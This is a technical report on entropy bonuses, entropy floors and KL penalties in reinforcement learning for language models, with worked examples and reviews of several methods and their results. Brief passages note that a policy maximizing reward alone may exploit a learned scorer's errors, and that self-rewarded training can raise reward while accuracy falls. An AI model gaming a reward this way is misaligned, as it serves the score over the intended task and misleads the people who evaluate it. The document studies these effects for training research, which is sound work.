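# Entropy penalties in learned policies: when they prevent collapse and when they only slow decline

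## What entropy measures and how learned systems narrow

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to train game players, robots and, more recently, language models that solve problems in mathematics and code. Over a long run, training tends to narrow what the system does. Behaviour that scored well early takes up more and more of the probability, and alternatives, some as good or better, become too rare to come up. Since 1991 researchers have countered this by adding terms to the training objective that favour spreading out the system's choices. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, is the usual measure of that spread, and the terms have names such as entropy bonus, entropy regularization and entropy penalty. How much protection they give is an open question, and it is harder to answer because people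 use the word "collapse" for several different things.

### Training by reward

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. In a language model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The policy also gives a probability to each whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward is a number that scores what the system did. A rollout is one answer, or one sequence of actions, sampled from the policy during training.

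A raw reward is hard to learn from because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on one problem and poor on another. Training instead uses the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than expected. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as A = Q − V, where Q is the expected return after taking a particular action and V is the expected return from that situation overall. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the probability of the others (*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, 2025). A negative advantage does the reverse.

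In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward usually comes from a verifier that checks the model's answer or runs tests on it (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). A common RLVR algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers score 1 for being right and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failed training runs, lists this as "advantage collapse" and recommends fixing the data and the sampling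 rather than the entropy.

Clipping limits how much one update changes a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one, and the objective stops rewarding a favourable change once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective rewards raising a token at 50% by up to ten percentage points in one update, but a token at 1% by only 0.2 points.

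Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is about 63%, so measuring pass@k at a large k can reveal rare correct solutions that a single sample would almost always miss.

### Entropy and the effective number of options

The entropy of a set of options with probabilities p is H = −Σ p log p. The term −log p measures how surprising an option would be, and H is its average. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats.

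If a model gives each of four possible answers a probability of 25%, its entropy is H = log 4 = 1.386 nats, the maximum for four options. If the probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the likely answer contributes 0.030 nats and each of the others 0.046, for a total of 0.168. The exponential, exp(H), converts entropy into an effective number of options, which is 4.00 for the even distribution and 1.18 for the uneven one. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, use exp(H) as a smooth substitute for the size of the support, the number of options with nonzero probability. That number is four in both examples, so it can't show that a policy has narrowed from the first distribution to the second.

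Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. If the answer at 97% is correct, the model is right 97% of the time, and if one of the rare answers is correct, it is right 1% of the time, but its entropy is 0.168 nats in both cases. The even spread is right 25% of the time, which is more often than a policy confident in a wrong answer and far less often than one confident in the correct answer.

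Entropy also depends on which options it is measured over. In *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review covering work from robot control to language models, Taricco (2026) distinguishes entropy over single actions, whole courses of behaviour, tokens and complete responses, and warns that they are not interchangeable. A model that opens its answer in ten equally likely ways but always gives 42 as the final answer has log 10 = 2.30 nats of entropy over its openings and none over its final answers. Training code for language models mostly tracks token-level entropy, because it can compute that directly from the next-token probabilities. Taricco notes that high token entropy need not mean useful exploration, and that low token entropy may mean confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting.

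### Bonus, floor and controller

The oldest remedy is to reward the policy for entropy. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested several learning rules for finding the best point of a function. One of them, which also maximized entropy, did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks. Mnih and colleagues brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, with A3C, an algorithm they tested on Atari games, motor control and mazes. They added the policy's entropy to the objective and reported that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a single mediocre course of action. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists the entropy bonus as a typical part of A3C.

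In general form, training with an entropy bonus maximizes

expected reward + α × H,

with α a chosen weight. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues made this sum the goal itself: the system should succeed at its task while acting as randomly as it can. The price is easy to compute in the example with four answers. Let the answer at 97% be correct and worth 1, and the others worth nothing. With α = 0.5, the lopsided policy scores 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 1.054, against exactly 1 for a policy that always gives the right answer. The objective now prefers a policy that is wrong three times in a hundred. With α = 0.1 the comparison goes the other way, 0.987 against 1.

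α is therefore hard to choose, and one value may not suit a whole run. In a later paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out that the right weight depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. They replaced the fixed weight with one that adjusts during training. The designer sets a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm uses gradient steps to raise α when the measured entropy is below this target and lower it when the entropy is above. Because the constraint applies to the average over situations, the policy can be nearly deterministic where the best action is clear and more random where it is not. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, adapted the scheme to language models, using a target band instead of a single target. The weight rises when entropy drops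 below the band and falls when entropy climbs above it, but stays within fixed limits so that a large swing in entropy cannot push it too far.

An entropy floor leaves the policy alone until entropy falls below a chosen level. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, give a clear version for language models. They average the entropy over the first updates of the run, set the floor H_low at a fraction of that average, and charge

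[max(0, H_low − H)]²

times a weight. With a starting entropy of 1.386 nats and a floor at half of it, the even spread pays nothing and the lopsided policy pays (0.693 − 0.168)² = 0.276. This is a soft floor. The charge starts from zero at the threshold and grows with the shortfall, so a strong enough pull from the reward can hold entropy somewhat below the line. Yang and colleagues measure entropy only over the more plausible tokens, weight it towards positions where the model's leading candidates are close, and add a small standing bonus besides.

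### The entropy bonus inside a KL penalty

Much language-model training uses a different brake. A KL penalty charges the policy π for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective,

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and the standard reason for it: where the reward comes from a learned scoring model, a policy that maximizes reward alone may exploit that model's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds the preservation of fluency and diversity as a motive, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty helps to maintain entropy during training.

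The link with entropy is exact. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π log(π / π_ref), and splitting the logarithm gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π),

where H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π log π_ref is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of the policy's choices as the reference would rate them. Subtracting β times the KL therefore adds β × H(π), an ordinary entropy bonus, and subtracts β times the cross-entropy, a charge for choices that the reference finds improbable.

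The same KL penalty can encourage or discourage spread, depending on the reference. If the reference gives four answers 25% each, the cross-entropy is 1.386 nats whatever the policy does, and the penalty is a pure entropy bonus up to a constant. If the reference is itself the lopsided distribution, an even policy has a KL of 2.08 nats and a copy of the reference has a KL of zero, so the penalty works against spread. A KL penalty protects the variety that the reference already has and penalizes any other variety, whereas a plain entropy bonus pulls towards an even spread over every available option. In a language model most of those options are nonsense, which is an objection Shen raises to the plain bonus.

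### A name with two signs

Papers use the term "entropy penalty" in opposite senses. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses it as the heading for a term that rewards higher entropy, and Yang and colleagues use it for a penalty on low entropy. Dhanakshirur and colleagues use it for a term that pushes entropy down, and note that earlier work almost always uses the opposite sign. Their reason is sensible for a model that learns from a single worked solution per problem. The standard loss does not measure where the rest of the probability goes, and lowering entropy can keep that probability off wrong answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) goes further and uses negative entropy as the reward itself.

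In the rest of this report, "entropy penalty" means a term that discourages low entropy, unless stated otherwise. The sign of the term matters in practice, but neither sign is a safe default. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward stands in for people's preferences. The experiment kept the optimizer, learning rate and pipeline fixed and changed only the sign of the entropy term. With a one-billion-parameter model, the run that encouraged entropy collapsed at a learning rate where the run that discouraged it did not. With 2.8 billion parameters, no weight on the term discouraging entropy gave a stable improvement.

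### Four meanings of collapse

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the output of language models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) finds that the entropy of each answer's first token, whose distribution depends only on the prompt, falls steadily over training. When models were trained separately on high-reward and low-reward examples, first-token entropy was much lower with the high-reward ones, so the increase in confidence came mainly from what the reward favoured. Sampled answers also grew more alike in meaning and style. Whether this narrowing is harmful depends on what kind of variation is lost.

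Entropy collapse occurs when the policy's entropy falls to near zero during training. On a question with one short correct answer, this may be the result of successful learning. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer even though others are also valid. For example, a model might always write proofs by induction or always tell the same story. Token entropy can stay moderate during mode collapse because the wording still varies.

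Loss of accuracy is a separate problem, and detecting it requires an outside standard of correctness. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes training in which a model earns reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. Reasoning improves at first, but later the model gets more problems wrong even as its reward climbs to the maximum of one, and it often ends up giving the same answer to every question. In this case the model grows more confident as it makes more errors, but in other cases accuracy can fall while entropy stays high.

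Epistemic compression, as used here, is the shrinking of the range of claims, strategies or answers that a system can still produce and tell apart. Unlike mode collapse, it concerns what the system is able to produce, not just what it usually produces. A model that argues by induction unless asked for another method has only a strong habit, as long as it can still carry out the other method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, come close to this idea without using the term. They define a strategy as a group of rollouts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. When they used prompts to test whether trained models could still reach different strategies, they found that distinct strategies had become increasingly inaccessible, and concluded that training had done more than prune poor options.

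The term has more than one meaning. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, uses it for the beneficial practice of deliberately designing a model, before training, to be too simple to learn patterns that will soon cease to hold in short-lived or noisy data. His examples include a simple regression on a few expert-chosen measurements, which held up better over time than a large network at predicting deaths in intensive care. Here the term means an unwanted loss of range during training, and evidence for one sense has no bearing on the other.

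### Sudden and gradual

This report tests the claim that entropy penalties prevent sudden collapse but not gradual degradation. The claim is plausible because these penalties act directly on the concentration of probability that often accompanies sudden collapse, but contain no information about which answers are right.

Existing criteria for collapse specify its depth more than its speed. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training for shorter answers, counts a run as collapsed when its reasoning shrinks below a set length and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. A run could meet that test after a sudden drop or after a gradual decline over a thousand steps. *What Broke & Why* defines a category of "late collapse" in which training is stable for about 80 steps and then fails suddenly while entropy falls. Huang and colleagues use "collapse"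 only for an abrupt drop in accuracy after a period of apparent success.

This report calls a collapse sudden when most of the loss of diversity or accuracy happens within a small part of the run, roughly a tenth of its steps. It calls degradation gradual when the loss builds up over many steps, or over successive generations of models, without such a sharp drop. The boundary depends on the length of the run, since a fall over 100 steps takes up half of a 200-step run but a twentieth of a 2,000-step run. It also depends on how often measurements are taken, because a gradual decline between two distant checkpoints looks sudden. Finally, it depends on which quantity is measured, since entropy can drop sharply in the first steps while accuracy is still rising.

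If a run failed abruptly even though its entropy penalty was active and had kept entropy up, that would count against the first half of the claim. Runs with fixed KL penalties have failed late and abruptly, but a KL penalty is only partly an entropy bonus, and a fixed weight does not guarantee any level of entropy. If adding only an entropy term stopped a slow loss of accuracy or range, that would count against the second half.

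## Theory: what an entropy bonus guarantees at the optimum

The theoretical case for entropy bonuses starts from a problem with an exact solution. A system chooses once among a finite set of options, each with a fixed reward r(a), and training maximizes expected reward plus a weight times entropy. Theorists call that weight (the α used above) a temperature and often write it as τ. The best policy has a short formula, and much of the theory of collapse follows from it.

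### The softmax optimum

The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the probabilities must sum to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another cannot improve the total, so every option must have the same marginal value. For option a, that value is r(a) − τ log π(a) − τ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(b)/τ) over all options b.

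This is the softmax distribution, π*. Substituting it back shows that any policy π scores τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*). The divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

At the optimum, the odds of option a over option b are exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ), so they depend only on the difference in rewards. Each extra τ of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.72. An exponential is never zero, so every option keeps some probability and the optimal policy cannot be deterministic. The entropy bonus prevents zero probabilities because it adds the term −τ log π(a) to an option's marginal value, and this term grows without limit as the option becomes rarer. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically, as the gradient of entropy diverging at the boundary, where some option has probability zero.

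With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but that probability can be negligible. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and an entropy coefficient of τ = 0.05, the optimal policy favors the first by odds of exp(20), or about 485 million to one. A training run would almost certainly never sample the second.

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives equal probabilities to actions with equal rewards. Without one, a policy that always gives the same one of two correct answers is as good as a policy that alternates between them, but any positive τ makes an even split the better choice. As τ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches a uniform choice among the best actions, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. For problems with many successive choices, *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm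 for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that exactly one of the optimal policies has the largest weighted entropy, and its algorithm approaches that policy by gradually lowering the weight on the bonus.

At the optimum, an entropy bonus protects against mode collapse, but only across the options over which entropy is measured. Suppose a model can word a proof by induction in ten ways and a proof by contradiction in one, and all eleven texts earn the same reward. The optimal policy gives each text equal probability, so it uses induction 91% of the time.

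### Four answers and one reward

The example again has four possible answers, with a reward of 1 for one of them and 0 for the others, and τ = 0.5. Then exp(1/τ) = 7.39 and Z = 7.39 + 3 = 10.39. The rewarded answer gets 71.1% of the probability and each of the others gets 9.6%. Entropy is 0.918 nats, or about 2.5 effective options. The score is 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.918 = 1.170, compared with 1.054 for the 97% policy and 1 for the policy that always gives the rewarded answer.

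The reward determines which answer the policy favours, and the bonus sets how much probability spreads to the other answers. As before, entropy is the same whichever answer is correct, but accuracy is 71% if the reward marks the correct answer and 9.6% if it marks a wrong one.

Because the policy is spread across answers, sixteen samples from the misdirected policy still include the correct answer about 80% of the time, whereas a deterministic policy that chooses the wrong answer never produces it. A bonus also reduces the effect of small errors in the reward. If a faulty scorer gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0.9 to the correct one, maximizing reward alone ends at zero accuracy, but with τ = 0.5 the policy gives the wrong answer 48% of the time and the correct one 39%.

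However, a fixed weight does not guarantee any particular level of entropy. At τ = 0.1, the rewarded answer gets 99.99% of the probability and entropy is 0.0015 nats. In practice this is entropy collapse, even though the policy exactly maximizes an objective that includes an entropy bonus.

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) formulates maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as maximizing reward subject to a minimum entropy. The solution is again a softmax, but now the temperature τ adjusts until the constraint holds. With four answers and a floor of 0.693 nats, half the maximum, τ is 0.39 and the rewarded answer gets 81% of the probability. The floor that keeps entropy from collapsing also caps accuracy at 81%, even on a question that the model could otherwise answer correctly every time. For this reason, Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to force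 high entropy on every token of a language model. Most tokens in natural language are nearly determined by what precedes them, and a few forced errors can corrupt a whole response.

*SAGE* (2026) derives the optimum when training uses both an entropy bonus with weight α and a KL penalty with weight β:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(y)/(α+β)).

The bonus weight appears only in the two exponents. Raising it reduces the influence of both the reference policy and the reward, without favouring any particular answer. *SAGE* calls this a form of global smoothing. The formula also implies that a large enough reward gap can overcome any fixed KL penalty.

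### Why a bonus can speed up learning

The best-known theoretical argument for the bonus is that it speeds up convergence. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied policies that keep a separate adjustable score for each action in each situation, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and update them using the exact gradient. Without a bonus, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and they proved that this method cannot achieve a better rate. With a bonus, the policy converges exponentially fast, but to the softmax optimum, which in the example above is right 71% of the time, rather than to the policy with the highest expected reward.

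The update rule makes the reason visible. In the one-choice case, each update changes an option's score in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − expected reward).

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1% and a wrong answer has 97%. The correct answer's score rises by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 times the step size. If the four options started at 25% each, it would rise by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 times the step size, about 19 times as much. A policy that is confidently wrong therefore learns very slowly. An entropy bonus effectively adds −τ log π(a) to each option's reward, which is large for rare options. At τ = 0.5, the bonus triples the rise in the correct answer's score, to 0.032 times the step size, and makes the dominant wrong answer's score fall eight times as fast.

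Without an entropy bonus, training depends heavily on the starting policy. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly if the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%. It no longer converges quickly if the first two probabilities are swapped, because the first update then raises the score of the second-best option more than four times as much as that of the best.

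Their guarantee also weakens as the number of options grows. If all K options start with equal probability, the gap after t updates is at most 5K²/t. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 therefore takes 8,000 updates with four options and 1.25 trillion with 50,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real run may do far better. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports that in problems with many situations, the unregularized method can take exponential time or longer even to bring the gap below a constant.

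Shen proved that, for language models trained without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. Learning therefore nearly stops as entropy approaches zero, whether the policy has settled on a correct answer or a wrong one. This is the strongest theoretical reason to prevent entropy collapse early in a run, while the policy still has much to learn.

### Large action spaces

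How much probability a given τ takes from the correct answer depends on the number of wrong answers. Suppose one answer in 50,000 is correct. With τ = 0.05, the correct answer has a weight of exp(20), about 485 million, against 49,999 for all the others together, so it gets 99.99% of the probability. With τ = 0.1, its weight is only 22,026, and it gets 31%. With four answers, τ = 0.1 does almost no harm, because there are only three wrong answers, each with the same small relative weight as before. The correct answer gets half the probability when τ is about 1/log N, where N is the number of wrong answers, which gives 0.91 for four answers and 0.092 for 50,000.

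Length makes the problem worse. If the options are whole responses of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are V^T of them, and log N becomes roughly T log V. Shen derives a bound with the same structure. He finds that a bonus makes one part of the possible loss shrink faster as training converges, but adds a bias of up to

τ × (T log V − log M),

where M is the number of optimal responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000, 1,000 tokens and a single optimal response, the bracket is about 11,900, and keeping the bias below 0.01 requires a weight under one in a million. The bound applies to entropy summed over the tokens, and averaging over tokens instead removes the factor T. It is also only an upper limit on the harm, so a large value does not show that harm will occur.

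Shen tested the idea on an artificial task with a single choice among 100,000 actions. Optimal actions earned a reward of 1, another 500 actions earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. On average over 20 runs, training with the ordinary entropy bonus did better than training without one when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but no better when there were five or one.

The bias at the optimum cannot explain that result, because the weights in the test were between 0.0005 and 0.0007, so small that the exact optimum puts practically all the probability on the best actions. Training probably fails because it rarely finds those actions. Given the starting scores Shen used, a typical optimal action begins with a probability of roughly two in 100,000. When only one action is optimal, it comes up about once in several hundred batches of 64 samples, while at least one of the 500 mediocre actions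 appears in most batches. The bonus pulls every action's probability towards one in 100,000, so it does not make the optimal action easier to find.

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real language-model training. They argue that a bonus moves probability from plausible tokens into a vast tail of invalid ones. If each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a response of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.01%, the leak in the τ = 0.05 example, this probability is 95% over 512 tokens and 44% over 8,192.

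Their experiments trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at different limits on response length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, small bonus weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every weight they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, the same weight lowered it from 64.1% without a bonus to almost zero, so an entropy bonus can evidently cause accuracy to collapse too.

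### Clamped entropy

Shen's remedy, AEnt, calculates entropy over part of the vocabulary. At each position it ranks the tokens by probability, drops the lowest-ranked fraction p, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and takes their entropy. The bonus therefore does not reward shifting probability to the dropped tokens. AEnt combines this clamped entropy with the adjustable weight and target band described above. In the artificial task, AEnt kept between 300 and 2,000 of the 100,000 actions and produced gains both when five actions were optimal and when only one was.

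Shen then compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary fixed bonus in three mathematics settings. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7,500 MATH problems | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, 40,000 OpenR1-Math problems | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
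| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 6,000 DeepMath problems | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

The ordinary bonus added less than one point in each setting, and AEnt added between 1.8 and 2.9. These gains are modest and may be partly noise. In the first two settings, Shen reports each method's checkpoint with the highest average test score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. He also averaged only four attempts per question. On AIME 2024, a contest set of 30 problems, AEnt's lead over GRPO in the first setting (21.7% against 19.2%) is three more correct attempts out of 120.

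The training curves show that in the first setting, GRPO's entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps. With the ordinary bonus, entropy began to swing widely at about the same time, and the scores of both methods levelled off. AEnt kept entropy stable, and its score continued to rise. It matched GRPO's best score after 35 hours of GPU time, while GRPO took 57 hours to reach that score. AEnt reached its own best score after 69 hours.

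Which part of AEnt was responsible is less clear. When Shen replaced the adjustable weight with a constant one, test scores were similar, but entropy rose sharply partway through and the responses grew longer and more repetitive. The adjustable weight therefore improved efficiency more than accuracy. The clamping was also mild in the language-model runs. With p at 0.33, two-thirds of the vocabulary stays in the calculation, so for 150,000 tokens the maximum entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. If clamping helped, vocabulary size alone does not explain why. Shen acknowledges having no theoretical analysis of clamped entropy.

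The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses and concludes that the importance of these bonuses depends heavily on context.

### When a bonus cannot cost accuracy

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, give a condition under which a bonus cannot make a less accurate policy optimal. Let Δ be the gap between the highest achievable accuracy and the next highest. Entropy averaged over tokens is at most log V, where V is the vocabulary size. A less accurate policy loses at least Δ in reward and gains at most τ log V from the bonus, so it cannot come out ahead if

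τ < Δ / log V.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log V is 11.9. If the best policy is one percentage point more accurate than the next best, the weight must stay below 0.00084. If the gap is one question in 1,000, the limit is 0.000084. Wan and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in their main experiments, which meets the condition only when the gap is at least 1.2 points. They report that weights above 0.01 made training unstable and led to collapse. Their entropy term is safer than an ordinary bonus because it applies only to responses the verifier marked correct.

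For softmax policies, the gap Δ is zero because accuracy can vary continuously, so there is no next-highest level. No positive weight then satisfies the condition. This agrees with the softmax formula, in which any positive τ leaves wrong options some probability. Wan and colleagues assume a strict gap and justify it by restricting the class of policies so that only discrete levels of accuracy are possible. The condition is best read as a guide to scale. A bonus is harmless when its largest possible value is smaller than any difference in accuracy that matters.

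### What the theorems assume

Mei and colleagues use exact gradients, which account for every option at every update, however rare the option is. Language-model training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so a correct answer missing from the sample gets no direct reinforcement. The policies Mei and colleagues study also have a separate score for each situation, whereas a neural network shares its parameters, so an update on one question can change the answers to others.

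A real training run may also never reach the optimum. The softmax formula does not describe the path to the optimum or the noise along the way, so it does not predict the swings in entropy that Shen saw with an ordinary bonus.

All the accuracy guarantees hold only if the reward favours correct answers. If it doesn't, faster convergence just brings the policy to the wrong distribution sooner.

The theory also assumes the task stays fixed. If the mix of questions or the scoring changes during training, the optimum moves, and an entropy weight that was harmless at first may become too large or too small. With majority-vote rewards, the policy's own answers determine what earns a reward, so the rewards in exp(r/τ) change with the policy.

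## Theory: why entropy falls during training, step by step

The softmax optimum is where training would settle, but entropy usually falls long before a run gets there. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the fall with a formula for how much a single update changes entropy.

### The covariance formula

Researchers call the scores behind a softmax policy its logits. Raising the logit of option a slightly changes entropy at the rate

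−π(a) × (log π(a) + H).

Since H is the average of −log π, raising the logit of an option less surprising than average lowers entropy, and raising that of a more surprising one increases it. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the remaining steps. Multiplying each rate by the change in that option's logit and adding up the results gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π, change in logit),

where the covariance weights each option by its probability. If an update changes each logit by a step size η times the option's advantage, then

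change in H ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A).

Take a policy that gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10%, with an entropy of 0.898 nats.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Log-probability | −0.511 | −1.204 | −2.303 |
| Advantage if only the first earns a reward of 1 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Advantage if only the third earns a reward of 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

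The advantages average to zero, so the covariance is just the weighted average of log-probability times advantage. With the first answer rewarded, it is

0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.511) + 0.3 × (−0.6) × (−1.204) + 0.1 × (−0.6) × (−2.303) = +0.23.

A step of η = 0.1 should lower entropy by 0.023 nats, and the exact fall, from recomputing the probabilities, is 0.024. Rewarding the third answer instead makes the covariance −0.14, so the same step raises entropy by 0.014. Rewarding an answer lowers entropy if the answer's probability is above exp(−H), here 41%, and raises it if the probability is below that, so rewarding the second answer would also raise entropy.

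Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalizing the third answer lowers entropy and penalizing the first raises it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested this by training on only correct or only incorrect rollouts. Entropy collapsed rapidly with the correct ones and stayed high with the incorrect ones.

Entropy usually falls because a pretrained model tends to be right where it is confident, which makes the covariance positive. Cui and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier questions. Some of the early fall in entropy is therefore ordinary learning by a model that already tended to be right when it was confident.

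### Which gradient the formula fits

The simple formula is exact to first order in the step size when a policy has a separate logit for every option in every situation and is trained with the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for its effect on the probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient, whose update rule Mei and colleagues analysed, changes a logit by η × π(a) × A(a), so the second term in the covariance becomes π × A.

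In the example, the ordinary gradient gives covariances of +0.081 and −0.024, with the same signs as under the natural gradient. But rewarding the first answer now narrows the policy 3.4 times as strongly as rewarding the third widens it, compared with 1.7 times under the natural gradient. Rare successes therefore do less to maintain entropy than the simple formula suggests. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language-model training rarely uses the natural gradient, because it takes a lot of computation, but they build their methods on its formula. Both versions of the formula also leave out the effect of shared parameters.

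### The fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and accuracy:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options, the law says that accuracy rises by a for each effective option lost. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. A policy at 0.25 nats is 0.28a below that ceiling, and one at 0.05 nats is 0.05a below it.

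The fits cover 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or code without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Switching between three training algorithms did not change the fitted curve. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 15% of training predicted later accuracy to within about one percentage point on average.

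That forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change had already happened by then. Many smooth curves will also fit two quantities that change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since other work using different models or off-policy data found different entropy patterns.

The law describes runs in which nobody controlled entropy, so it does not show that raising entropy would raise the ceiling. When Cui and colleagues controlled entropy, they found no relationship between its level and accuracy. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect on entropy at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other baselines. A KL penalty also kept entropy steady but reduced accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats the causal link as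 an open question because some researchers have improved performance by minimizing entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Instead of an entropy bonus, Cui and colleagues propose restraining the few tokens that lower entropy most. For each token in a batch, they multiply its log-probability minus the batch average by its advantage minus the batch average. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. Those top tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average of 0.003, so the average would be negative without them. This helps explain how treating a few tokens in 10,000 differently can change how entropy evolves over a whole run.

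Clip-Cov randomly drops some of these tokens from the update, up to two in every 10,000 tokens in the batch, chosen from those whose product lies between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps the highest-ranked tokens in the update but penalizes the policy for moving away from the probabilities it gave them when it generated the rollouts. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the level where it flattened out under plain GRPO. Both methods improved average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Neither sets a minimum for entropy, and *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

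Hao and colleagues criticize the estimate behind these methods for assuming that entropy is the same across all the questions in a batch. Whether a token counts as likely depends on the alternatives at its own position. Suppose the average entropy in the batch is 0.25 nats, and a token has a probability of 30%, or a surprise of 1.20 nats, at a position with 2 nats of entropy. The token's surprise is below average for its position, so rewarding it narrows the policy there. But its surprise is far above the batch average, so the estimate treats it as a rare token and wrongly predicts that rewarding it widens the policy.

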